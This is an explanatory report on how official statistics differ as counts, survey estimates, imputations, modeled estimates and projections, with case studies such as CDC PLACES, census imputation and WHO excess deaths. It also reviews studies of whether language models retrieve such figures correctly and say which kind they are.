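# Whether language models tell modeled estimates from measured counts, and how they could be taught to

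## What separates a measured count from a modeled estimate?

Figure status is how a published number was produced. A number may come from counting cases, taking a sample, filling gaps in the records by a rule, using a statistical model, or extending a past trend into years that nobody has observed yet. Statistical agencies generally record the method in a footnote, on a methods page or as a code in the database. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now reproduce the agencies' figures for people who never open the methods page. It is not yet known whether the models' answers include each figure's status, or how developers and agencies could make them do so reliably.

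"Model" has two meanings in this subject. A language model is the AI system that writes the answer, while a statistical model is the calculation behind the figure and usually doesn't involve a language model.

### The kinds of figure

A measured count comes from recording each case or reading an instrument. Registered deaths and dollars paid out of a government account are both measured counts. The World Health Organization's *The true death toll of COVID-19* (2021) gives an official toll of 1,813,188 COVID-19 deaths as of 31 December 2020. That number is exact to the last digit because it is a sum of reported deaths. But exact digits don't prove that anyone counted, because software can print a statistical model's result to as many places as the user likes.

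A survey estimate is a number for a whole population that statisticians infer from a sample, with a margin of error. The U.S. Census Bureau uses such estimates to check its census. After the count, it runs a separate survey, the Post-Enumeration Survey, which is its main way of assessing census quality according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2020 Decennial Census*. The Bureau estimated that the 1990 census missed a net 1.61% of the population and that the 2010 census had an error of 0.01%, too small to distinguish from zero.

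According to the U.S. Census Bureau (2021), imputation "fills in missing information using other available information". The Bureau used this method to add about 1.2 million people to the 2000 census count, according to a Supreme Court opinion reproduced by FindLaw.

A modeled estimate is a number that a statistical model computes from related data, sometimes for a place where nobody observed what is being estimated. For example, WHO estimates that Sierra Leone had 7,900 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times. *High SARS-CoV-2 seroincidence but low excess COVID mortality in Sierra Leone*, a study that compares its own result with WHO's, gives a range of 480 to 15,700 for WHO's estimate.

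A projection is the furthest from observation, because it is a number for a time that nobody had yet observed when it was produced. Some agencies call it a forecast. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025), part of an international standard for exchanging statistical data, uses "estimate" for a quantity that already exists and "forecast" for one that will exist later. Statisticians need a projection to calculate excess deaths, because they must first know how many deaths to expect. Our World in Data's *Excess mortality* describes its own baseline as a "projection based on previous years". WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths worldwide in 2021 at 10.4 million, or 17.9% above the expected level, which implies a baseline of about 58 million deaths. This projection is unusual because WHO calculated it after the year was over. But it extends the historical trend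 as if the pandemic had not happened, and no later count can confirm it, because a 2021 without the pandemic never took place.

Everyday language doesn't clearly separate these kinds, mainly because "estimate" can mean either a survey result with a known margin of error or a statistical model's output for a town that no surveyor visited. Official databases often put both under one status code.

Any of the five kinds of figure can be "provisional," which in SDMX means that the agency produced the value by its standard method but almost certainly expects to revise it. A count of registered deaths is provisional while certificates are still arriving. WHO's May 2021 statement that the pandemic had killed at least 3 million people in 2020 was a provisional modeled estimate, which WHO called preliminary and replaced the following year with another modeled estimate. Revision changes a figure's vintage,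 the edition of the dataset it comes from, but usually not its kind.

### How CDC PLACES makes its estimates

PLACES, a public dataset from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the percentage of adults with a given disease or habit in counties, towns, census tracts and ZIP code areas across the United States. A county's figure for adults who saw a dentist, for example, does not come from a local survey, though it looks as if it does.

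PLACES draws on the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a large health survey that can describe a state fairly well. The survey reaches too few people in most counties to describe them directly, and it reaches no one in many small areas. PLACES therefore uses multilevel regression and poststratification to produce local estimates. CDC describes the procedure for the 2025 release, which applies it to 40 measures.

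The regression comes first. For each measure, CDC's statisticians fit an equation that predicts how likely an adult is to have the condition. The predictors are the person's age, sex, race or ethnicity and education, together with the share of adults in the county who live below 150% of the federal poverty level. The equation also has a separate adjustment for each state and each county, which statisticians call a random effect. In outline:

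log(p / (1 − p)) = personal characteristics + county poverty + state adjustment + county adjustment

Here p is the probability that an adult with given characteristics in a given county has the condition. Not every measure uses every predictor. The county adjustment lets any local answers influence the prediction. Where a county has few respondents, the fitting procedure keeps the adjustment close to zero, so the prediction is based on the answers of similar people elsewhere.

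Poststratification turns those probabilities into a figure for a place. The statisticians take the number of residents of each description from census data, multiply each number by the matching probability, add up the results and divide by the total number of adults. For counties they use annual population estimates. For smaller areas they start from the 2020 census counts for individual blocks and combine them. To show the uncertainty, they simulate the whole calculation 1,000 times, then publish the average as the estimate and the range of the middle 95% of results as its interval.

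A toy case with a single characteristic makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose the equation predicts that 10% of younger adults and 20% of older adults have some condition, and that a county's adults are 70% younger and 30% older. The estimate for the county is

0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 20% = 7% + 6% = 13%

In a county of 10,000 adults, an estimated rate of 13% becomes 1,300 people, a multiplication CDC recommends to users who want numbers of people instead of rates. This estimate could be produced without anyone in the county answering a question about their health. If the age mix shifted to half and half, the estimate would rise to 15%, even with no new information about anyone's health.

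Suppose the county in the toy case ran a prevention program that cut its true rate to 8%. The estimate would stay near 13%, because the age mix had not changed, unless the survey included enough residents to move the county adjustment. For this reason, the State of Oregon's *Local Level Data* warns readers against using PLACES to judge local programs, rank places by overall health or track local change over time. It recommends directly collected survey data wherever they exist, including Oregon's own survey results for counties.

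In CDC's validation studies, the modeled estimates had strong or moderate correlations with direct survey estimates for states, counties and towns. This is good evidence for the general pattern but weaker evidence for any one value. The comparison is also possible only where a direct estimate exists, which excludes many of the places where the model is most needed. In some cases CDC declines to model at all. According to release notes in PolicyMap's *CDC*, a data vendor's guide to the dataset, the 2025 release has no estimates for Kentucky or Pennsylvania on measures from the 2023 survey because those two states had not collected data over enough months.

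A PLACES percentage combines survey answers, census population numbers, and a poverty rate that is itself a survey estimate. Most published statistics are similar mixtures. It makes sense to name each one after the step that takes it furthest from observation, which for PLACES is the model.

### Where a count shades into inference

That convention is hard to apply to the census, which most people would consider a clear example of a count. The Census Bureau mails a form to every address on a national list and sends staff to the addresses that do not reply. It also consults administrative records and asks neighbors or landlords how many people live in a unit. It imputes the number of residents at addresses that remain unresolved.

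In the 2000 census, the Census Bureau imputed data for an address when it could not tell whether the address was a housing unit, whether the unit was occupied, or how many people lived there. It gave the address the characteristics of a donor, typically the nearest unit of the same type that had also failed to mail back its form. Statisticians call this hot-deck imputation when the donor comes from the same census rather than an earlier one.

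Imputation added 1.2 million people, or 0.4% of the national total. It raised North Carolina's population by 0.4% and Utah's by 0.2%. North Carolina won the last seat in the House of Representatives, which Utah missed by fewer than 900 residents. If the Bureau had entered zero for every unresolved case, Utah would have won the seat.

Utah sued, and the Supreme Court decided *Utah v. Evans* in June 2002. Utah argued that inferring unknown households from known ones is "sampling", which a federal statute forbids in the population figures used to divide up House seats. It also argued that the Constitution's requirement of an "actual Enumeration" obliges the Bureau to find evidence of each person.

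Justice Breyer, writing for the Court, rejected both. On the statute, he used the government's example of a librarian who wants to know how many books a library holds. If she counts the books on every tenth shelf and multiplies by ten, she is sampling. If she tries to count every book but finds gaps left by borrowed ones, and uses the neighboring books to estimate how many are missing, she is filling gaps in a count. The two procedures differ in their overall plan, how they choose data and their immediate aim. Breyer conceded that these might be differences of degree, but held that they were large enough to put imputation outside the statute.

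On the constitutional question, he pointed out that census takers have long accepted the word of neighbors, landlords and postal workers. Such hearsay, he wrote, is no less inferential than imputation and not necessarily more accurate. Even the part of the census that everyone calls counting therefore includes some inference. But he kept the ruling narrow, limiting it to a case where the Bureau had tried to reach every household, the inference affected a tiny share of the population, and entering zeros instead would have been far less accurate.

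Justice O'Connor disagreed on the statute and thought that imputation was a form of sampling. Dwyer agreed in *Utah v. Evans*, a law review note on the case, and called the method "sampling in disguise". The dispute continued in September 2025, when a group of Florida plaintiffs sued over the statistical methods of the 2020 census, including the imputation of people in group quarters such as dormitories. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, a three-judge court dismissed the case in February 2026 because it was filed too late, and dismissed a new complaint in July for lack of standing. The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice cites *Utah v. Evans* as having settled that limited imputation is constitutional, but asks the justices to rule on standing and timing.

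The Court held that a total can be an enumeration in the constitutional sense even if it includes some imputed people. That doesn't mean someone observed those people, so the ruling doesn't settle how to describe the figure to readers. "A count, of which about 0.4% is imputed" is accurate and short. The 0.4% is a share of people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Examining Operational Quality Metrics* (2021) gives a count imputation rate of 0.93% for 2020, but that is a share of addresses, and the comparable rate for 2000 is 0.55%.

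### Status and accuracy

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *A Framework for Data Quality* (2020), which US agencies wrote for data of every type, defines accuracy as how close a figure is to the true value, regardless of the method that produced it. By this definition, the order from count to projection does not rank figures from good to bad.

The Census Bureau's own record gives a small demonstration:

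| Census | Share of population added by imputation | Net error, from later checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.34% | 0.8% to 1.4% too low |
| 1990 | 0.02% | 1.61% too low |
| 2000 | 0.42% | 0.49% too high |
| 2010 | 0.39% | 0.01%, not distinguishable from zero |

Ranking these four census totals by how much imputation they contain would not rank them by accuracy, because the census with the least imputation had the largest net error. Four censuses are too few to establish a cause, and net error can be near zero when people missed in one place are offset by people counted twice in another.

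Countries reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021. WHO's modeled estimate of excess deaths over the same two years, released in May 2022, was 14.9 million, with a range of 13.3 million to 16.6 million, according to UN News' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19*.

The reported number is a count, but it includes a death only if the patient had a test or a diagnosis and a doctor then certified COVID-19 as the cause. Those steps often failed. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) lists unequal access to tests, differences in diagnostic capacity and inconsistent certification as the reasons reported deaths are a poor guide in many countries. Its method doesn't depend on the cause of death, because it takes each month's deaths from all causes and subtracts the number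 expected. Where a country's death records were incomplete, the team predicted the total with a statistical model.

Much of the world lacks the records needed to count deaths by cause. WHO estimates that 61 million people died in 2023, but countries sent it cause-of-death information for only about 21 million. Excluding vague or unspecified causes left meaningful information for about 12 million, a fifth of all deaths.

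Undercounting explains only part of the gap between 5.4 and 14.9 million, because the two figures measure different things. Excess deaths include people who died of other illnesses because they could not get care. The modeled figure is very probably nearer the true number of deaths caused by the pandemic, directly or indirectly. The reported count is too low even for deaths from the infection itself, but we can't tell from the excess figure by how much.

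WHO has since revised the series, and in May 2026 it put excess deaths for 2020 through 2023 at 22.1 million, against 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. The new series has global deaths 6.2% above the expected level in 2020, or some 3.6 million people if expected deaths were close to the 2021 number. Adding the 10.4 million for 2021 gives roughly 14 million for the two years, a little below the 2022 estimate and inside its range. The series also shows that the reported count became less complete, though it was still a measured count. There was nearly one additional death for every reported one in 2020 and about nine by 2023, which WHO attributes largely to the decline in testing.

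Modeled figures can still be unreliable. PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, from WHO's regional office for the Americas, notes that ten countries accounted for about 68% of the total, so a bad model for one large country could shift the global figure. Estimates for a small country can be very uncertain. In Sierra Leone, the upper end of WHO's range is more than thirty times the lower end. *High SARS-CoV-2 seroincidence but low excess COVID mortality in Sierra Leone* uses its own method and estimates 6,900 excess deaths, with a range of 1,500 to 15,000. This doesn't confirm WHO's estimate of 7,900, although the two are close, because the study covers three years and people aged 30 and over, while WHO's figure covers two years and all ages.

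### Status and a language model's confidence

Whether a language model reproduces a source's number correctly is a separate question from how the source got that number. A language model may reproduce "14.9 million" correctly because the figure appeared in many news stories, but it is still a modeled estimate. The same system may swap two digits in the death toll at the end of 2020 and give it as 1,831,188, an error that doesn't turn the count into an estimate. Poor recall can affect both kinds of figure. *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, by Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, found that ChatGPT and Gemini retrieved the right value for 0% of its questions on federal payment records and 2.1% of those on PLACES.

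The two doubts also have different remedies. A language model can resolve uncertainty about a published number by finding the right table. Looking up the toy county's 13% confirms that it is the published figure, but the figure is still an estimate from a regression.

Ordinary hedging words such as "about" do not show whether a number was counted or modeled. "About 1.8 million deaths" may mean that the writer rounded a count, that the source was an estimate, or that the language model had low confidence in the number. A reader needs a word such as "reported" or "modeled" to know whether anyone counted the deaths.

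## Do language models say which kind of figure they are citing?

No published study appears to have measured how often language models label the figures they cite as modeled, counted or projected without being asked. Such a study would ask a model ordinary questions, such as what share of a county's adults have asthma, and record how often its answers include such a label. Researchers have instead concentrated on whether the number in the answer matches the source.

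Recent benchmarks follow the same pattern. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of language models on official statistics about Nigeria, compares itself with its nearest predecessors on three properties: whether statistics back the answers, whether the questions come in Nigerian languages, and whether the design matches countries with languages. None of the three concerns whether a figure is modeled or measured. The benchmark also takes each indicator from a single source, because sources disagree. For instance, the World Bank's development indicators and the national reports of the Demographic and Health Surveys give different total fertility rates. This gives graders one right answer, but it removes the cases where readers would most need to know how each organization arrived at its figure.

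The existing evidence concerns three steps a model must complete to say whether a figure is a modeled estimate or a measured count. It must have information about how the agency produced the figure, connect that information with the figure while answering another question, and include it in the answer. These steps can be called "knowing", "noticing" and "telling", where "knowing" means only that the model can explain the method on request.

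### A pilot with two federal datasets

The most detailed evidence comes from the pilot that Mendoza and colleagues ran at the US General Services Administration in July and August 2025. They tested whether chatbots could retrieve federal data at all, drawing on PLACES and on USAspending, the Treasury's database of federal grants, contracts and loans. PLACES consists of modeled estimates and USAspending of financial records, so the pair would also have suited a test of whether chatbots say which kind of figure they are citing, but that was not the team's aim.

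The study used 18 questions about PLACES and 22 about USAspending. Retrieval questions asked for a number, such as the percentage of adults with asthma in Miami-Dade County, Florida, in 2022. Method questions asked how the dataset works, for example how PLACES generates its estimates. Interpretation questions required a comparison or a calculation, such as finding the county in Indiana with the highest rate of doctor's visits.

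The first round took place on 24 July, with the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and Gemini (2.5 Flash). The team put each question to each chatbot ten times, always in a new chat, and graded every response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or no answer. The chatbots mostly failed to retrieve the correct values. On PLACES, ChatGPT gave a wrong number in 73% of trials and Gemini declined to answer in 63%. Many of the wrong numbers came from confusing the survey year with the release year. Most PLACES values are released two years after the survey they are based on, so the values for 2022 are in the 2024 release, but the chatbots typically looked in the 2022 release.

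The models did far better on questions about method. ChatGPT answered 93% of those on PLACES correctly and Gemini 88%, and both scored 100% on USAspending. The team's explanation is that methods are described on ordinary web pages, which search tools can find and training data includes. Many federal sites load the values with JavaScript, and those pages take more resources to collect and are usually missing from training data.

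On 28 July the team tried better prompts, asking ChatGPT six retrieval questions for each dataset in seven ways. The simplest was the bare question. Others asked for citations, asked ChatGPT to justify its choice of source, named the dataset, or asked for a database query, with and without a link to the documentation. The last included the relevant database record. Prompt wording alone left accuracy at 4.2%, and only 17% of ChatGPT's queries were valid. When the prompt included the record, ChatGPT gave the right value nearly every time.

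For the final round, on 1 August, the team connected a chatbot directly to the two databases. They used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for linking language models to outside tools. Suppose a user asks what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018. The model uses the tool descriptions to choose one that fetches PLACES data. It fills in the year, the measure's code and the type of area, and sends them to a small server program. The server uses them to query the database and returns the result, and the model writes the answer.

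The team tested Claude Sonnet 4 with and without this connection. On ten new PLACES questions, Claude without the connection gave no values and explained where to find the data. With the connection, it was right in every trial. On USAspending, Claude failed on 15 of 22 questions without the connection. With it, Claude correctly answered 89.5% of the 19 questions the team's server covered, although seven of those were method questions. Averaged over the two datasets, accuracy rose from 18% to 95%.

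Three USAspending questions needed data that the server could not reach. On some of them, the connection led Claude to misuse the tools it had and give a wrong number where it had earlier given none. Across both datasets, Claude declined to answer in 3.4% of trials with the connection. In early trials without one, ChatGPT had declined 22% of retrieval questions and Gemini 80%. Because these are different models, the comparison can't show how much of the difference the connection caused.

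Some of the pilot's numbers conflict. The summary gives a baseline accuracy on PLACES of 2.1% for the two chatbots together, while the body of the report gives 5% for ChatGPT and 0% for Gemini. The description of the last round gives ten trials per question, but the chart captions for PLACES give five. These conflicts are small compared with the rise in accuracy from almost nothing to 100%. A bigger limitation is that all three models date from 2025, so the retrieval scores are a poor guide to what current systems can find.

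### What the answer keys rewarded

The pilot's appendix lists the expected answer to every question, and none of the retrieval answers requires the word "modeled" or "estimated". For asthma in Miami-Dade County, the expected answer is 9.0%, or 9.1% after adjusting for age, so a chatbot that called 9.0% a count of patients would still have given the expected number.

Another question is what percentage of people in one census tract in the District of Columbia "rate themselves in fair or poor health". The wording suggests that residents of the tract answered a survey, though PLACES may have had no answers from them. The expected answer is 15.10%, and a chatbot that gives only that number leaves the reader with the wrong impression.

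One expected answer does depend on uncertainty. Asked whether Brooks County or Cameron County has more diabetes, the chatbot was supposed to reply that Cameron's figure is slightly higher, but that the confidence intervals are too wide for the difference to be meaningful. This is a good standard for reporting precision, but a reader still wouldn't learn that a statistical model produced the figures, because survey estimates have confidence intervals too.

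The team did not apply that standard throughout. In the last round, one question asks whether physical or mental distress was more common in a single ZIP code in 2019, and the expected answer is physical distress, at 12.2% versus 12.0%. Even in Kings County, New York (Brooklyn), which has millions of residents, the first-round key gives an interval of 10.5% to 13.0% for smoking, so a gap of 0.2 points in one ZIP code is very probably meaningless. Another question asks in which year from 2018 to 2022 Nassau, New York, had the fewest adults without health insurance. Answering it requires comparing five years of modeled values, although Oregon's guidance on PLACES warns against using the data to follow local change over time.

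The expected replies to the USAspending questions also include a caveat only when the question asks for one. A method question asks about the limits of the defense spending data and how they should qualify an answer. The expected reply is that the government holds the data back for 90 days and leaves some out. Another question asks which agency had the largest contract obligations in fiscal 2023. The expected reply is the Department of War, with $579,672,665,249, and it does not mention the missing contracts.

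The 93% score on method questions is the best available evidence that chatbots know how PLACES works, but four of the six questions refer to "estimates" or to the "estimation model", so their wording reveals that the figures are estimates. One of these asks how the place-level estimates "are validated in the PLACES model". The remaining two of the six, on the definition of short sleep and the use of age-adjusted rates, have little to do with whether figures are measured or modeled. ChatGPT could evidently explain the method to someone who named the dataset and already knew that it contained estimates, but nobody asked it whether the 9.0% in Miami-Dade came from a count, a survey or a model.

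Claude may have described its PLACES answers as model-based estimates. The team does not report how often it did, because the grading scale had no category for this.

### A growth table with a projected year

In an experiment at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose chatbots for figures of mixed status within one answer. The test, reported in *StatGPT*, was part of their case for a system that sends queries to official databases. The prompt asked for a CSV file (a plain-text table) of the G7 countries' economic growth rates from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. Conversable Economist quotes it in a blog post about the paper, also titled *StatGPT* (2026).

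The team entered the prompt 25 times. ChatGPT was correct 34% of the time over ten attempts in a single conversation and 17% over ten attempts in separate conversations. In the other five attempts, the team first loaded the publication, and accuracy fell to 14%. The team presumably scored individual numbers rather than whole tables, since 34% of ten attempts would be 3.4 tables. Each complete table would contain 56 numbers, covering seven countries over eight years.

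Seven of those 56 numbers were projections, going by either the April or the October 2025 edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025). The October edition prints the word "Projections" above the columns for 2025 and later, and nothing above 2018 to 2024. The April edition treats 2025 the same way, since the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) refers to "estimates and projections for 2025–26".

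The growth test may have used an older edition. In slides from May 2025 titled *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, Tebrake (2025) checked a chatbot's figure for government debt against the October 2024 edition. If the growth test also used that edition, its 2024 figures were also projections, because the IMF published the edition before the year ended. In that case, 14 of the 56 figures would be projections.

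The October 2025 edition gives Germany's growth as −0.9% in 2023, −0.5% in 2024 and 0.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure is an IMF projection, published with more than two months of the year still to go. Without the heading that marks it as one, a reader would think Germany's recession had ended in 2025, when the IMF only expected growth to return.

The prompt did not ask ChatGPT to mark the projected year. The published results are rates of correct answers, and neither the IMF's summary of the paper nor Conversable Economist reports a score for marking projections. The five attempts with the publication loaded would be the most interesting to examine, because ChatGPT had received the label, so missing information could not explain its absence from the tables. The CSV format may have made an omission more likely, because it has no heading that spans several columns, and ChatGPT would have had to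 rename the 2025 column or add a new one.

Late in 2025 the IMF's chief statistician described what appears to be the same experiment. *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese 2025) reported that most of the numbers were close but wrong, and argued that such errors are more dangerous than wild ones because readers are less likely to notice them. Britain's Market Research Society (MRS) saw similar results when it asked several chatbots a question about UK statistics. Every answer was within the expected range and sounded authoritative, but few were right and no chatbot was right repeatedly.

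A projected growth rate of 0.2% looks the same as an actual one, even when the chatbot has copied the figure correctly. Tebrake wrote that his biggest fear was that people would find the results plausible and ignore the AI disclaimer. Even readers who take the disclaimer seriously can't use it to tell a projection from an actual figure, because a general warning that chatbots make mistakes applies equally to the 2024 and 2025 figures.

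The two experiments had different results when ChatGPT was given the source. In the federal pilot, it was right almost every time when the prompt contained the database record. In the IMF test, it did slightly worse with the source than without it. The most likely reason is that the pilot gave ChatGPT a short structured record that contained the answer, while the IMF gave it a long publication full of similar-looking tables. Five attempts are also too few to show that loading the document did any harm.

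### Footnotes that stay unread

NORC's *Measuring Large Language Model Understanding of Federal Statistical Data* comes closest to a direct finding on whether language models use the notes in which agencies explain a figure's status. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, is building a tool that lets federal agencies check how well language models handle their data. NORC tests Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 with and without material about the dataset in the prompt, and specialists review the responses.

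NORC concludes from this work that footnotes, release notes and revision documents hold critical context which AI systems "frequently miss unless explicitly prompted". Chatbots in the federal pilot similarly explained a method once someone asked about it. NORC's work involves newer models, so the problem is harder to dismiss as a weakness of 2025 systems.

But it is a lesson from a project and comes without a rate, so "frequently" could mean a third of responses or nearly all of them. The list also doesn't distinguish a model that missed the footnote from one that used it to choose the right number but left it out of the answer. Both failures leave a reader unable to tell whether 15.10% came from a survey, but they are different problems for a developer.

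Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez at the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, found a similar divide when they tested language models on questions about public education and workforce data. The models were often accurate and useful when asked to define a term or describe where to find data. Their answers were much worse when a question required a specific value, such as enrollment at a particular school, and worse still when the task was to write code. The evaluation therefore supports the pilot's finding that models are better at explaining than at retrieving. It doesn't address whether an answer with the right enrollment number also described where the number came from.

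### Impossible precision

Language models can identify a problem yet fail to act on it, even when the evidence is in the prompt. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested this with fabricated statistics in more than a million trials on six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

In each trial, the model read a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. It then gave a single estimate. The researchers varied how one source, often an outlier, supported its figure. That source either stated the figure without support, described a sensible method with valid statistics, or described the same method with statistics that could not be true.

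The retention scenario used a confidence interval that was far too narrow. A sample of 2,400 customers with a retention rate of 75% should have a 95% interval about 3.5 percentage points wide:

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035

The fabricated interval ran from 74.97% to 75.03%, which is nearly 60 times too narrow. When shown this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six models identified the specific flaw in at least 95% of trials. The best model identified a subtler error in the marketing scenario only 23% of the time. The review prompt also led every model to criticize every valid claim, so the 95% result doesn't show that the models could tell good statistics from bad.

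In the thread, the impossible interval did little to reduce a source's influence. Pradhan and Goley measured that influence as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (outlier's figure − average of the other sources)

An influence of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the outlier's figure. In one example, the other sources stood at about 82% and the outlier claimed 49%. Sonnet 4.5 called the outlier's narrow interval suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the source significant weight, and arrived at 52% to 55%, an influence between 0.8 and 0.9. Across all the models and scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a sensible method increased the source's influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

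In the retention scenario, Sonnet 4.5 identified the flaw every time it reviewed the claim alone. In the thread, it questioned the interval in its written reasoning in 29% of trials, and in about half of those it still endorsed the source. Sonnet therefore both raised the problem and withheld its endorsement in roughly 15% of trials. The same calculation gives about 5% for Opus 4.5. Written reasoning may not fully record how a model reaches its answer, but the final estimates also show that the models gave the problem little weight.

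Pradhan and Goley also trained linear probes on Qwen and OLMo, the two models whose internal workings are open to researchers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's internal activity. When the models were given the claim alone, probes for telling impossible statistics from valid ones scored an average of 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the thread, those scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56, while probes for whether the method sounded legitimate still scored 0.83 and 0.92. This suggests that in the thread the models mostly did not register the flaw, rather than registering it and leaving it out of their responses, though a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent.

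The team then tried to correct the behavior with instructions. A general request to think critically had no meaningful effect. They also tried a checklist naming the exact statistical errors to look for, which is unrealistic because it requires knowing the errors in advance. The table gives each source's influence before and after the checklist, calculated from the changes the team reported.

| Model | Impossible statistics, before → after | Valid statistics, before → after |
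|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

In Pradhan and Goley's tests, all six models gave valid statistics more influence than impossible ones when prompted with the checklist, and by a wider margin than without it. Their conclusion that prompts produce "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment" is therefore stronger than their results support. GPT-5.4 cut the influence of the impossible statistics almost in half and barely changed its treatment of the valid ones. Opus and Sonnet also discriminated better, but they heavily discounted the valid statistics too. An instruction to flag modeled figures could do similar harm if a model responded by calling everything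 an estimate.

This experiment is about false statistics, whereas a modeled estimate is usually legitimate. A model should reject the impossible interval, but it only has to describe CDC's 9.0% properly. The task also called for a single estimate, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have warned a user in a longer answer. Still, it shows that a model may not perform a check during another task, even if it performs that check well on request.

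### Asked and unasked

The evidence of a gap is strongest for the step from knowing to noticing. That evidence comes mainly from one experiment on a different kind of problem, and there are arguments both ways about how far it applies to telling modeled estimates from measured counts.

Language models could find it harder to notice whether a figure is modeled or measured than to notice an impossible interval. The interval was visible in the thread, and a model needed only arithmetic to see that something was wrong. But nothing in a value of 9.0% shows that a regression produced it. To find that out, the model must recall how PLACES works or read the documentation, even though the user has asked only about asthma.

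On the other hand, flagging a figure's status may be easier once the model makes the connection. The models in the message threads had to choose between sources that disagreed, but a model reporting a PLACES value has no such conflict to resolve. Writing "an estimated 9.0%" adds only two words, and a model that has just read CDC's own descriptions has seen the values called estimates. Chatbots that search the web may well use the word fairly often already.

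Almost no one has measured how often a language model that notices whether a figure is modeled or counted tells the user. A chatbot might leave this out because it never connected the figure with the method behind it, or because the user asked for a percentage and it kept the answer short. NORC's finding is compatible with both explanations. Language models probably explain well-documented methods reliably when asked and mention them much less reliably otherwise, but no one has measured the size of the difference for any dataset.

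Better retrieval alone will not make language models say whether a figure is modeled or measured, and it may make the missing label more serious. A reader who checks a wrong number against the CDC website will find the mistake and may also come across the methods page. If the number is correct, the reader will see that it matches and may stop there, without learning that it is a modeled estimate.

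For now, the dependable way to learn from a chatbot whether a figure was measured or modeled is to ask how the agency produced it. But people will ask only if they already suspect that the answer matters. Someone who wants to know how many residents of a census tract rate their own health as poor has little reason to wonder whether anyone there took part in the survey.

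## How do figures lose their labels before a language model reads them?

Language models learn largely from web pages, and most pages that mention an official figure were not published by the agency that produced it. Luke Keller, who leads AI work at the U.S. Census Bureau, told a panel that "a lot of our data reaches the public through indirect sources", according to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*. He called this an old problem that language models amplify. People who copy a figure from one page to another usually keep the number but may drop the words that explain its status.

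### From the table to the training set

Agencies usually keep a figure's status outside the cell that holds the number, as the IMF did with its "Projections" heading. An SDMX database stores the value in one field and the status code in another, and software may read a missing code as "normal". In either case, someone who copies only the number loses its status.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the energy language models use to produce text, has a table comparing four ways of running a model by the energy needed per token (a word or part of a word). Three of the values were measured. The fourth combines savings from two separate studies to estimate the energy use of a setup that nobody tested. The paper calls this value a projection, though "modeled estimate" fits better because it doesn't concern the future. Only the caption and the last column distinguish it from the measurements, so a chart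 of the energy values alone won't show which one was estimated.

A press release shortens the account further and may leave out that a figure was modeled. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* explains that the IEA works from a model of server shipments and the power those servers draw, not from meter readings. The IEA's press release, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, reports the 17% without marking it as modeled. Modern Power Systems, a trade publication, then repeated the increase as fact. Readers of either page would probably be surprised that Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* includes another estimate for the same year of about 788 TWh. Part of the gap arises because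 that estimate includes cryptocurrency mining and the IEA's doesn't.

Figures can lose their remaining labels at the last stage, when developers building a training set use programs to reduce each web page to plain text. These programs try to keep the article and discard menus and other clutter, but they can also discard captions, footnotes and table headings. For instance, the main text of Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* compares a chatbot query with a Google search, but the date of the search figure, 2009, appears only in a footnote.

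Tables lose labels especially easily. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of the energy, carbon emissions and water behind a prompt to Google's chatbot. One automatic conversion of the paper to plain text kept the numbers and column headings but lost the row names. The values 0.24, 0.03 and 0.26 now appear in one column, with nothing to show that they are watt-hours, grams and milliliters. If the row names had also marked each figure as measured or modeled, the conversion would have lost that too.

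### Where 3 watt-hours came from

The best-known figure for a chatbot's electricity use is 3 watt-hours (Wh) per query, or ten times as much as a web search. De Vries (2023) estimated it with two rough calculations, rather than measuring it, in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the journal *Joule*.

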